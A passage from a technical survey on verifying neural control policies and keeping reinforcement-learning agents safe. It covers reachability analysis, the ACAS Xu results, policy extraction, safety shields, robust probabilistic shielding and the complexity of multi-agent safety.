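A tool can also bound many steps in one calculation instead of starting again from a box at every step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this as running the bounds once over T copies of the system. This method usually gives tighter sets but takes more computing. *TTT* (2024) adjusts this trade-off to fit a computing budget, and produced reachable sets with the same error 20–70% faster than earlier hand-tuned schedules.

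More recent tools handle longer runs and more complicated dynamics. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) enclose each non-linear part of the dynamics between linear pieces, then solve an optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no. They report better results than two established tools, CORA and OVERTVerify. Their running example is a car, controlled by a network with 500 hidden units, that has to reach a goal region within 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. The proof covers a very small set of starting states, with initial positions spanning only 0.05 in each direction and initial heading and speed only 0.01. Covering a 1 × 1 square of starting positions at that resolution would take 400 separate analyses, or 40,000 if heading and speed could each vary by 0.1 as well.

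A discrete model can also miss what happens between two decisions, when a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) addresses this by alternating two calculations. The first bounds the network's command, and the second follows the robot's continuous motion while it holds that command until the next decision.

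### Does the collision-avoidance system avoid collisions?

The Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu did not show whether aircraft that follow the advisories stay apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked this by working backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them under the networks' advisories. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to make this feasible.

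Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly and manoeuvre ideally, and an intruder that only flies straight. The proof failed even though these assumptions favoured the system. They refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed a collision.

These assumptions make the negative result more convincing, since a real intruder can fly straight. They would have limited the value of a successful proof, which would not have covered an intruder that turns. The finding concerns networks that compress an early prototype, not the system in operation, but those networks had passed most of their single-advisory checks.

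Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did prove related networks safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within set bounds. When they loosened the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters. A regulator would therefore want to know how often real aircraft exceed the bounds used in the proof.

Backward analysis also overestimates the sets of states it computes. For neural feedback loops in general, a refined algorithm in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) removed 88% of this excess but needed 2.5 times as much computation.

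### Verifying a simpler policy instead

If the network makes verification too hard, an engineer can replace it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether an obstacle is closer than two metres.

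A tree trained only on the network's recorded decisions can make a small mistake and end up in states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, labels the states it reaches with the actions the network would choose, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters more. A state's weight is the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions, so a state whose two actions have values of 10 and −50 counts 600 times as much as one whose actions have values of 10 and 9.9.

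Each path through the tree is a short list of comparisons with a single action at the end, so standard solvers can handle it easily. Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree that provably never loses a toy version of the game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they had learned from.

The proof covers the tree and its modelled environment, so an engineer who verifies the tree but installs the network has proved nothing about the installed controller, however closely the two agree. In an example from Gross, a language model wrote the weights of a policy network that met a fuel-reserve requirement, then edited them to match a dataset of optimal actions more closely. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the network now violated the requirement. Restoring compliance took a round of feedback from the model checker.

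Installing the tree solves this if a tree of reasonable size can perform the task. VIPER's trees for Pong took quantities such as the ball's position as input. A policy that receives only camera images would first need another component to extract such quantities, and the proof would depend on that component being correct.

### Policies with a memory

A robot that loses sight of a pedestrian behind a parked van should still account for the pedestrian. Recurrent neural networks make this possible by keeping a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from its previous values and the new observation. The robot's action then depends on the whole history of observations.

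The tool that builds Markov chains from the environment's states alone does not work for recurrent policies, because the same position can lead to different actions depending on the hidden state. Adding the hidden state to the model can create a new state for almost every history. A finite automaton can be extracted from the network instead, but Marzari and Marchesini (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. The hidden state can also be bounded with intervals, but these include combinations of values that no real history produces.

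Marzari and Marchesini settle for an estimate. Their method, RNN-ProVe, records which hidden states occur in which situations during training and trains a classifier to recognise the feasible ones. It then draws random hidden states, discards those that the classifier rejects, and counts how often the policy chooses an unsafe action in the rest. They tested it on robots navigating small grids:

| Grid | Exact baseline | RNN-ProVe, with margin of error | Sampling without the classifier |
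|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% in 223 seconds | 1.42% ± 1.0 points | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% ± 1.05 points | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 points | 4.94% |

RNN-ProVe took less than a twentieth of a second in each case. The last column shows how many false alarms infeasible histories cause. The "exact" baseline counts violations exactly, but on the 8 × 8 grid it uses the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their close agreement there does not test whether the classifier is right. On the 4 × 4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini could list the feasible states exactly, and the results hardly changed.

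The percentages are shares of the feasible hidden states, not accident rates. The margins hold with 99% confidence, provided that training covered the histories that matter. For the 16 × 16 grid, the violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. More samples would not narrow this range much, because the classifier's error accounts for 1.64 points of the margin, about twice the estimated violation rate.

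## Can an agent be kept safe while it learns?

A proof about a trained policy stops applying when training resumes, because every update changes the network, and verifying the network again after each of a million updates would take far too long. A learning agent also has to try actions whose effects it does not know yet. A shield checks the agent's actions instead of its network, so its guarantee is the same whether the agent has trained for a month or acts at random.

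In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shielding from work on ordinary reactive systems to reinforcement learning. Before training starts, they compute the shield from a safety property and a model of the environment.

### Finding the states that are already lost

An action can make an accident unavoidable without causing any harm at the time. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state is (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At each step the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. This changes v by at most 1, and d then falls by the new v. If d reaches 0 or less, the car has crashed.

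In state (1, 2) the car has not crashed yet, but it is too late to stop. Braking lowers the speed to 1, which still takes the distance to 0, and keeping the speed is worse. A shield therefore has to forbid keeping the speed at (3, 2), because that takes the car to (1, 2). A device that checked only one step ahead would permit it, since the car does not crash on that step.

To find all such states, the algorithm starts with the set W₀ of states without a crash and shrinks it in rounds:

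Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action from s leads only to states in Wₖ }

With finitely many states, the rounds eventually stop removing any. The set W that remains is the winning set. It is also the greatest fixed point, the largest set that another round would leave unchanged. An agent that starts in W and takes only actions that keep it in W never crashes, which makes W an inductive invariant.

For the car, the first round removes (1, 2). The second removes nothing, because the car can reach (1, 2) only from (3, 1) or (3, 2), and it can brake instead in both. If the top speed were 3, there would be another round. The first would remove (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), and the second would remove (3, 3), because even braking there leads to (1, 2).

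With a top speed of 2, the shield permits these actions:

| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Brake | None (lost) |
| 2 or 3 | Keep, accelerate | Brake, keep | Brake |
| 4 or more | Keep, accelerate | Brake, keep, accelerate | Brake, keep |

The general construction by Alshiekh and colleagues has four steps:

1. Translate the safety property into a monitor automaton with an error state, as in model checking.
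2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, which specifies what the agent may observe after each action. This abstraction can be much coarser than the real environment, but it must include everything that can really happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. The environment chooses observations and the agent chooses actions, and the agent wins if it never reaches the error state.
4. Compute the winning set and permit exactly those actions that stay in it.

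The first automaton matters when a property depends on the past. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Under its solution, the agent may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second could fill the tank.

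Because the shield treats the environment as an opponent, it guards against the worst case. Suppose the road to the wall may slope, so that a moving car sometimes travels one unit further than its speed. State (2, 2) is then lost as well, and a car at speed 2 has to start braking at distance 5 instead of 3. The shield applies the same restriction whether the road slopes often or almost never.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. Correctness means that no shielded run violates the property and the agent always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation would then be possible whatever the agent did next. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. On a flat road, for example, a shield built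 for sloping roads brakes earlier than necessary because it cannot detect that the road is flat. If the real environment does something that the abstraction excludes, neither guarantee holds.

### Masking an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. With masking, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the agent picks from a list of permitted actions. At (3, 2), the only permitted action is "brake". With replacement, or post-posed shielding, the agent picks any action, and the shield substitutes a safe one if necessary.

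Masking is equivalent to learning in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs therefore converges here too, provided it can observe the shield's state. Tabular Q-learning is one such algorithm, but deep Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee even without a shield. Masking requires an algorithm that can handle a changing set of actions, while replacement works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that is already trained.

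When a shield replaces an action, it is unclear which action should get the credit. Suppose the car at (3, 2) proposes to keep its speed, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns a reward. The learning algorithm can penalize the proposal, or it can credit "keep speed" with the reward that braking earned. Under the second rule, the car learns to rate "keep speed" as highly as "brake", and without its shield it might then drive into the wall. Penalizing the proposal makes this less likely but does not rule it out, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training, whichever rule was used. A masked agent also needs its shield after training, because it has learned nothing about the actions that were missing from its lists.

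They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15 × 9 grid world with a moving opponent, an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action, or were punished when the shield corrected their choice, found a worse path.

In these experiments, the shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones in all the test domains, and in most of them they learned faster. A simulated car controlled by a deep Q-network never crashed with its shield, while the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. However, the models for the grid worlds were exact. A shield built from a coarser model blocks more harmless actions, so how much reward the agent loses depends mostly on the quality of the model.

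### Who writes the model?

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without some model no one can know which actions are safe in which states. But the model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. For the simulated car, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

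Writing even a small model takes skills that many machine-learning engineers lack. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) give this as one of two reasons why researchers have rarely used shields in practice. The other is a lack of software, which they address with TempestPy, a Python library that connects shield synthesis to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user supplies a model, a property, a risk threshold and a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. The library then computes the shield and wraps it around the environment.

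TempestPy removes the programming obstacle but leaves most of the modelling work to the user. It can generate the model automatically only for a family of grid worlds that comes with it. For anything else, the user has to write one. The library also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### Limiting the risk of each step

The robot that crosses a room in two steps has no winning set at all, because even its slow steps carry some risk. A shield that tolerated none would have no action to permit. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. TempestPy calculates the risk of taking action a in state s as

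risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a grid where the agent can slip into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably often but fell into the lava throughout training.

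This method can let the total risk exceed the threshold because m(s′) is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, and nothing makes it do so. Suppose that at every step the agent can choose between a safe path and a shortcut with a 1% risk of an accident. With a threshold of 5%, the shield permits the shortcut every time. If the agent always takes it, the total risk exceeds 5% on the sixth step.

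Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the specified threshold. For thresholds above zero, this is true of each action's risk but not of the whole run's, because risk can accumulate over many actions. At a threshold of zero, it is true of the whole run as well, because the agent never takes any risk. They used a threshold of zero in a second experiment, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary.

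### Why a limit on total risk is harder to enforce

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that limit the risk of the whole run. Ideally, such a shield would be both safe (it keeps every agent within the limit) and fully permissive (it never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit). When no risk is allowed, a shield that permits exactly the risk-free actions is both. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can be both.

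The proof uses a robot that a coin toss sends into the left or the right corridor. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the total collision probability may not exceed 0.5. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one corridor, whether left or right, has a collision probability of exactly 0.5, which is acceptable, but a robot that would take it in both always collides.

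Now the robot is in the left corridor and chooses the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the acceptable left-only policy. If the shield allows the shortcut, it must block the one on the right to stay safe, which interferes with the acceptable right-only policy. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done in the other corridor, which the shield never observes. An engineer with access to a fixed policy could look up that choice, but a shield has to work for any policy, including one that is still changing.

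Heck and colleagues compare several compromises between guaranteeing safety and leaving the agent free to act. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every branch it did not take. It allows every acceptable policy, but also some that break the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It is always safe, but in their experiments it was hardly more useful than a shield that tolerates no risk.

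A third kind, the saturated shield, is safe but cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. For example, it might always allow the shortcut on the left and never on the right. To approach such a shield, Heck and colleagues start with one that permits only the safest actions and add permissions for choices the agent has made. After each addition, they compute the risk of the worst policy the shield would now allow, and they withdraw the permission if that risk exceeds the limit.

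The shield can grow in this way while the agent learns, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could allow the left shortcut whenever the coin sent the robot left, and the right shortcut whenever the coin sent the robot right. The robot would then always collide, even though each decision would look safe.

The next table gives results for agents that had learned to pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell in the last three columns gives the probability of failure and then the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed.

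| Task | Failure without shield | Limit | No risk tolerated | Limit on each step | Built between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 5% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 4.7%; 84% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 20% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 20% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |

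The shield with a limit on each step performed inconsistently. In the corridor it blocked almost everything, in the next two tasks it blocked nothing and broke the limit, and in the last it did better than the shield built between runs. Predicting these results would have required computing the total risk. Heck and colleagues measured how many actions each shield allowed but not how much reward the agent earned, so the table does not show whether allowing more actions increased the reward.

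The safer method also needs more computing. On the small drone task, the shield built between runs answered about 700 queries a second and used over 400 MB of memory, while the one that tolerates no risk answered 2,700 and used about 2 MB. The slower rate is still fast enough for many robots. The method requires exact knowledge of the MDP's probabilities, which is a more serious restriction.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

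In practice, engineers estimate probabilities from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with a range and require the total risk to stay within the limit for every value in the range. They call a model with such ranges a robust MDP.

Their shield uses a violation budget, which starts at the risk limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and declares the budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected budget after the step is no larger than the current one. A state in which the accident has happened needs a budget of 1, and every other state needs enough to cover the risk of the safest policy from there.

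For the two-step robot, the budget starts at 0.15. A fast first step leads to a collision with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves a budget b, so the condition is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.15

which gives b ≤ 0.056. A slow second step, with a risk of 0.02, fits within this budget, but a fast one does not. The robot may still randomise and go fast with a probability of up to 0.44, the same figure that came from calculating the risk of the whole plan.

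Budgets also solve the problem of the two corridors. Before the coin toss, the robot must divide its budget of 0.5 between them. If it declares a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the average is 0.5, and it may take the left shortcut but not the right one. Every acceptable policy has a matching division. This does not contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields use only the agent's choices so far, while here the agent must also set budgets for branches it may never reach.

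Uncertainty makes the budget tighter. Suppose the robot has taken 1,000 fast steps and collided 100 times. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a range for the collision probability from such counts, is about 0.08 to 0.12. If the slow step's risk is known exactly, the shield has to use 0.12 as the fast step's risk. After a fast first step, the robot may then go fast again with a probability of only 0.14 instead of 0.44. With 10 collisions in 100 steps, the interval would extend to about 0.18. That exceeds the entire budget, so the robot could choose a fast first step only as part of a random mix.

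Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that complies with the shield respects the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that the best compliant policy earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy, and exactly as much if the shield uses exact worst-case risks. The reward result also assumes that each sequence of states and actions in the shield's simplified model corresponds to only one sequence of real states. This is always true if the shield uses the full model.

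For an unknown environment, both results depend on the true probabilities lying inside the learned ranges. The experiments used a 95% confidence level for this. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data were misleading, rather than a chance of failure on each run, and in that case the shield may be wrong for as long as it is in use.

Data also cannot prove that an event is impossible, since 10,000 samples without a transition might have missed it. The engineer therefore has to know either which transitions exist or a minimum probability for any that do.

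The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields built on single estimates often missed the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, but with few samples they greatly reduced the agent's reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. With more data, the reward approached what an agent earned when the true probabilities were known. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, so the theorem is much stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

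All of these samples came from a simulator. If an engineer had to collect them on a real robot, the 100 collisions in the example would be the kind of harm the shield is supposed to prevent. The guarantee covers the agent while it learns its task, but not the collection of the data used to build the shield.

### Improving the shield during training

Shields for finite models do not transfer directly to a robot with continuous positions and speeds. For this case, Anderson and colleagues designed REVEL, which calls a verifier inside the training loop. Its policy combines a neural network with a simple backup controller and an inductive invariant for that controller. At each step, REVEL uses a hand-built worst-case model of the environment to check whether the network's action would keep the system inside the invariant. If so, the robot takes that action, and otherwise the backup controller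 takes over.

Such a backup may be safe but too cautious. Suppose the first proof for the car covers speed 2 only at distances of 5 or more. At distance 6 and speed 2, the car then has to brake, because keeping its speed would take it to distance 4, which the proof doesn't cover even though the car could still stop from there.

REVEL addresses this by improving the backup as well. It starts with a simple controller that has been proved safe, adds a network, and trains the network with the controller as backup. It then fits a new simple controller to imitate the combined policy, proves this one safe, and starts again. The verifier can run repeatedly during training because it examines only the simple controllers. Anderson and colleagues report that REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits expected cost, did not. They also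 found that REVEL could learn better policies than earlier methods of verified exploration.

### Calling the shield only where it is needed

A shield for a small finite model can be little more than a lookup table, but a shield for continuous inputs may have to solve a set of logical constraints at every step. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the slowdown on Particle World, a navigation task where an agent has to avoid obstacles. Running the agent with a shield that checked every action took 31 to 40 times as long as running it without one. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the extra computation went into confirming actions that were already safe.

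The agents needed the shield. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on the task and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each would act unsafely.

Their solution verifies the network first and uses the shield only where the proof fails. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool for finding unsafe inputs, divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not. The verifier Marabou then checks the probably safe regions and moves any region with a counterexample to the unsafe group. This left around 60,000 small unsafe regions, too many to search at every step, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

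In Particle World, the shield was now active for 29–45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to 13–22 times. This is a clear improvement, but still a heavy burden for a robot with a small processor. On a second task, navigation without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification there to save time, so those agents have only the statistical assurance of ε-ProVe.

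For the braking car, the verifier has to prove that the network's action keeps the car in the winning set. Proving only that the action does not cause a crash on the next step would not be enough. At (3, 2), the network could pass that weaker test and still keep its speed, which would take the car to (1, 2), where the shield would have no safe action left.

The division into safe and unsafe regions is also valid only for the network that was verified, so a single training update would invalidate it. In Particle World, formal verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours for each agent, which is too long to repeat after every update. Verification-guided shielding therefore suits agents that have finished learning, and Corsi and colleagues leave its use during training to future work.

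## What becomes harder when several agents learn together?

The proofs and shields described so far apply to one agent learning in an environment whose rules stay the same, though the engineer may not know them exactly. If a second robot learns in the same building, each robot becomes part of the other's environment, so that environment changes as the other robot learns. Some of the new difficulty comes from the size of the problem, but much of it would remain even with a far faster computer.

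### The model outgrows the checker

A shield for one robot with five possible moves has five actions to check in each state. For ten such robots, a central shield may have to check all 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state.

The number of states also grows. El Mqirmi and colleagues report about 15,000 states for their flag-collecting task with one agent and about 820 million with three. Each of the six flags is either collected or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The reported figures would fit if each agent could be in 234 situations, since the task would then have 64 × 234 states with one agent and 64 × 234³ with three. A fourth agent would bring the total to about 190 billion. In the COOL-MC tests, Storm ran out of memory at about three million states.

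Shields have the same problem. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In one of their examples, a platoon of ten cars, the state variables are the speed of each car and the distance between neighbouring cars. With speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and distances in whole metres, two cars have about 50,000 states and ten cars have more than 10³².

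This growth makes the problem larger but doesn't change its type. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a team with a shared reward, a fully visible state and a single controller is still an MDP, whose actions are the joint actions. Standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A neural network can learn without listing the states, but an exhaustive checker must list them, so El Mqirmi and colleagues check a simplified model.

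### Teammates that keep changing

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and the team's reward favours (1,0). To make this concrete, suppose two robots face each other across a doorway that only one can use at a time. Choosing 1 means entering and choosing 0 means waiting. The team's rewards, with numbers added for illustration, are:

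| | Robot 2 waits (0) | Robot 2 enters (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits (0) | 0 | 6 |
| Robot 1 enters (1) | 10 | −20 (collision) |

As long as robot 2's policy π₂ stays fixed, robot 1 faces an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities are averages over what robot 2 might do:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over robot 2's actions a₂. If robot 2 enters with probability 0.1, robot 1 can enter every time and meet a collision limit of 0.15. Now suppose a training update raises robot 2's probability of entering to 0.3. Robot 1's network is the same as before, but its collision probability is now 0.3. The proof was correct for the old P₁, which no longer describes robot 1's environment.

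In a team of ten, a proof about one agent's policy therefore lasts only until any of the ten networks changes.

Checking each update separately does not solve this. Suppose both robots currently always wait, and each has a new policy that always enters. A verifier checks each new policy against the other robot's current policy and confirms that it is safe, because the other robot waits. Both proofs are correct, but if the engineer installs both updates, the robots collide. The engineer has to verify the two updates together, or install one before checking the other.

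Learning also becomes less reliable. Each robot does best to enter when the other waits and to wait when the other enters. If both repeatedly switch to their best response at the same moment, they alternate forever between waiting together and colliding. This is an extreme case, since real algorithms change policies more gradually. But Garrido-Merchán notes that the convergence guarantee of Q-learning no longer applies, and that an agent's stored experience comes from a joint policy that no longer exists. El Mqirmi and colleagues, whose agents each train their own deep Q-network, also list missing convergence guarantees among the challenges of multi-agent learning.

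Even if the learners settle, they may settle on a poor joint action. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates this with a game in which both agents receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, agent 2 tries its actions at random. Agent 1 then earns −3.33 on average from action 0, −4.67 from action 1 and 1.33 from action 2, so it learns to prefer action 2. Agent 2 learns the same preference, and the pair ends up with 4 instead of 10. Penalizing dangerous combinations, as the −20 does here, makes this worse, because a heavier penalty lowers the averages of actions 0 and 1 further.

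A common remedy is a central critic, a network that evaluates joint actions during training. The critic receives the partner's action as input, so it does not have to average over the partner's behaviour. According to Garrido-Merchán, this solves only part of the problem because the joint policy that the critic evaluates keeps changing.

### Safety that no agent can ensure alone

At the doorway, a central shield can block (1,1) and permit the other three joint actions. Under decentralised execution, each robot needs its own list of permitted actions, and neither has access to the other's next action.

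The most cautious rule is to permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Under this rule, robot 1 cannot enter because robot 2 might, and robot 2 cannot enter for the same reason, so the only joint action left is (0,0). The robots never collide, but they also never get through the doorway, and the team earns 0 instead of 10.

The opposite rule would permit any action in at least one safe pair. Entering is safe for each robot if the other waits, so the rule would let both enter, and they could collide. Brorholt and colleagues use the same three safe pairs, with states instead of actions, to show why looking at only one agent's part of a safe set can lose the information about which combinations are safe.

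A compromise is to let robot 1 choose freely and require robot 2 to wait. Every combination is then safe, and (1,0) is available again. Adalat and colleagues recover it this way, by making "always wait" a proved obligation of agent 2. But this rules out (0,1). Any pair of separate lists that allows both (1,0) and (0,1) also allows (1,1), so someone has to decide in advance which robot gives way.

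Separate lists rule out more safe joint actions as the team grows. If ten robots share the doorway, a joint action is safe only if at most one robot enters, which leaves 11 of the 1,024. Separate lists can allow at most two of these 11, by letting one robot choose whether to enter and making the other nine wait.

Sometimes the cautious rule leaves no safe policy. In the platoon studied by Brorholt and colleagues, each car must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car ahead. A car cannot stop the car behind from running into it, and after such a crash it stands still and can no longer control the gap in front. So no car with another behind it has a safe strategy of its own. Knowing the distance to the car behind doesn't help. The car needs an assurance that the driver behind will brake, which human drivers also rely on.

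### What each agent cannot see

In the doorway example, each robot knew everything about the situation except what the other would choose. Robots in different rooms also have different information about the world.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models a single agent that receives observations instead of the state. The agent can summarise everything it has observed as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. With two agents, this belief is no longer enough to predict what happens next, because agent 1 also has to predict agent 2's action, which depends on observations that agent 1 never received.

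*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, in work dating from 2000) determined how much harder this makes planning. The problem is to decide whether a given model has a joint policy that earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps, fewer than the number of states.

| Who decides | Complexity | Time needed in the worst case |
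|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One controller with incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete | Exponential for known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial, most likely doubly exponential |

The first two results are older, and Bernstein and colleagues proved the third. They also proved that the problem is just as hard for three or more agents whose combined observations fully reveal the state, and Garrido-Merchán credits the 2002 journal version of their paper with extending this result to two agents.

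A doubly exponential time could come from the number of possible policies. Suppose each agent receives one of two observations at each step and then chooses between two actions. Over five steps, each agent has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible observation histories, and a policy needs an action for each. That gives 2⁶², or about 5 × 10¹⁸, policies for one agent and about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of policies for two. The number of histories is exponential in the number of steps, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories.

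The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover an n × n grid with tiles of given types so that every pair of neighbours matches. They turn the puzzle into a problem for two agents:

1. The environment draws two squares of the grid at random. It reveals one to each agent, bit by bit.
2. Each agent names a tile for its own square, without knowing the other's.
3. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must match. The top left corner must have a specified tile.
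4. The team gets 0 if every check succeeds and −1 otherwise.

Each agent's policy has to contain a tile for every square in advance, because the agents can't compare squares and then choose two tiles that fit together. The expected reward is 0 only if the two policies describe the same correct tiling. For n = 1,024, the agents receive only 40 bits between them, but each policy has to cover more than a million squares.

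This reward example is also a safety problem, because the team earns an expected reward of 0 only if no draw leads to a failed check. Deciding whether two agents with separate observations can guarantee that they avoid failure is therefore just as hard.

### When no algorithm can decide

With general temporal requirements, there may be no algorithm that solves the problem, even slowly. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied distributed synthesis, the task of constructing a program for each of several processes so that together they satisfy a temporal formula for every possible input from the environment. They proved that this task is undecidable for LTL, even with two independent processes that each receive their own input, which means that no algorithm can determine for every LTL requirement whether suitable programs exist. As *Symmetric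 Synthesis* (2017) explains, the proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer for all programs.

Finkbeiner and Schewe later showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the problem is undecidable if and only if the system has an information fork. A fork exists when two processes whose programs are still to be found each receive information from the environment that the other cannot work out. Two robots with separate cameras form such a fork. If the second robot also receives the first robot's camera feed, the fork disappears and the problem becomes decidable.

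A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. In *Synthesizing Distributed Systems*, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) describe the running time of synthesis for processes in a line, with information flowing one way, as nonelementary, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, bounds it.

These results rule out a general tool that is sound, always gives an answer, and handles every team and every LTL requirement. They leave several narrower goals open:

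- **Checking a given team.** The results concern finding policies. If the engineer already has policies with finite memory and a finite model of the environment, the team forms a Markov chain, and a model checker can decide whether it is safe if the chain fits in memory.
- **Finding a solution without proving that none exists.** *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes a search for programs up to a certain size, which raises the limit whenever it finds nothing. Such a search can succeed on an undecidable problem, but it may run forever if there is no solution.
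- **Solving easier classes of problems.** Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, present two algorithms that find optimal policies in polynomial time for certain teams with a goal to reach. The classes they analyse include teams whose members move and observe independently of one another.

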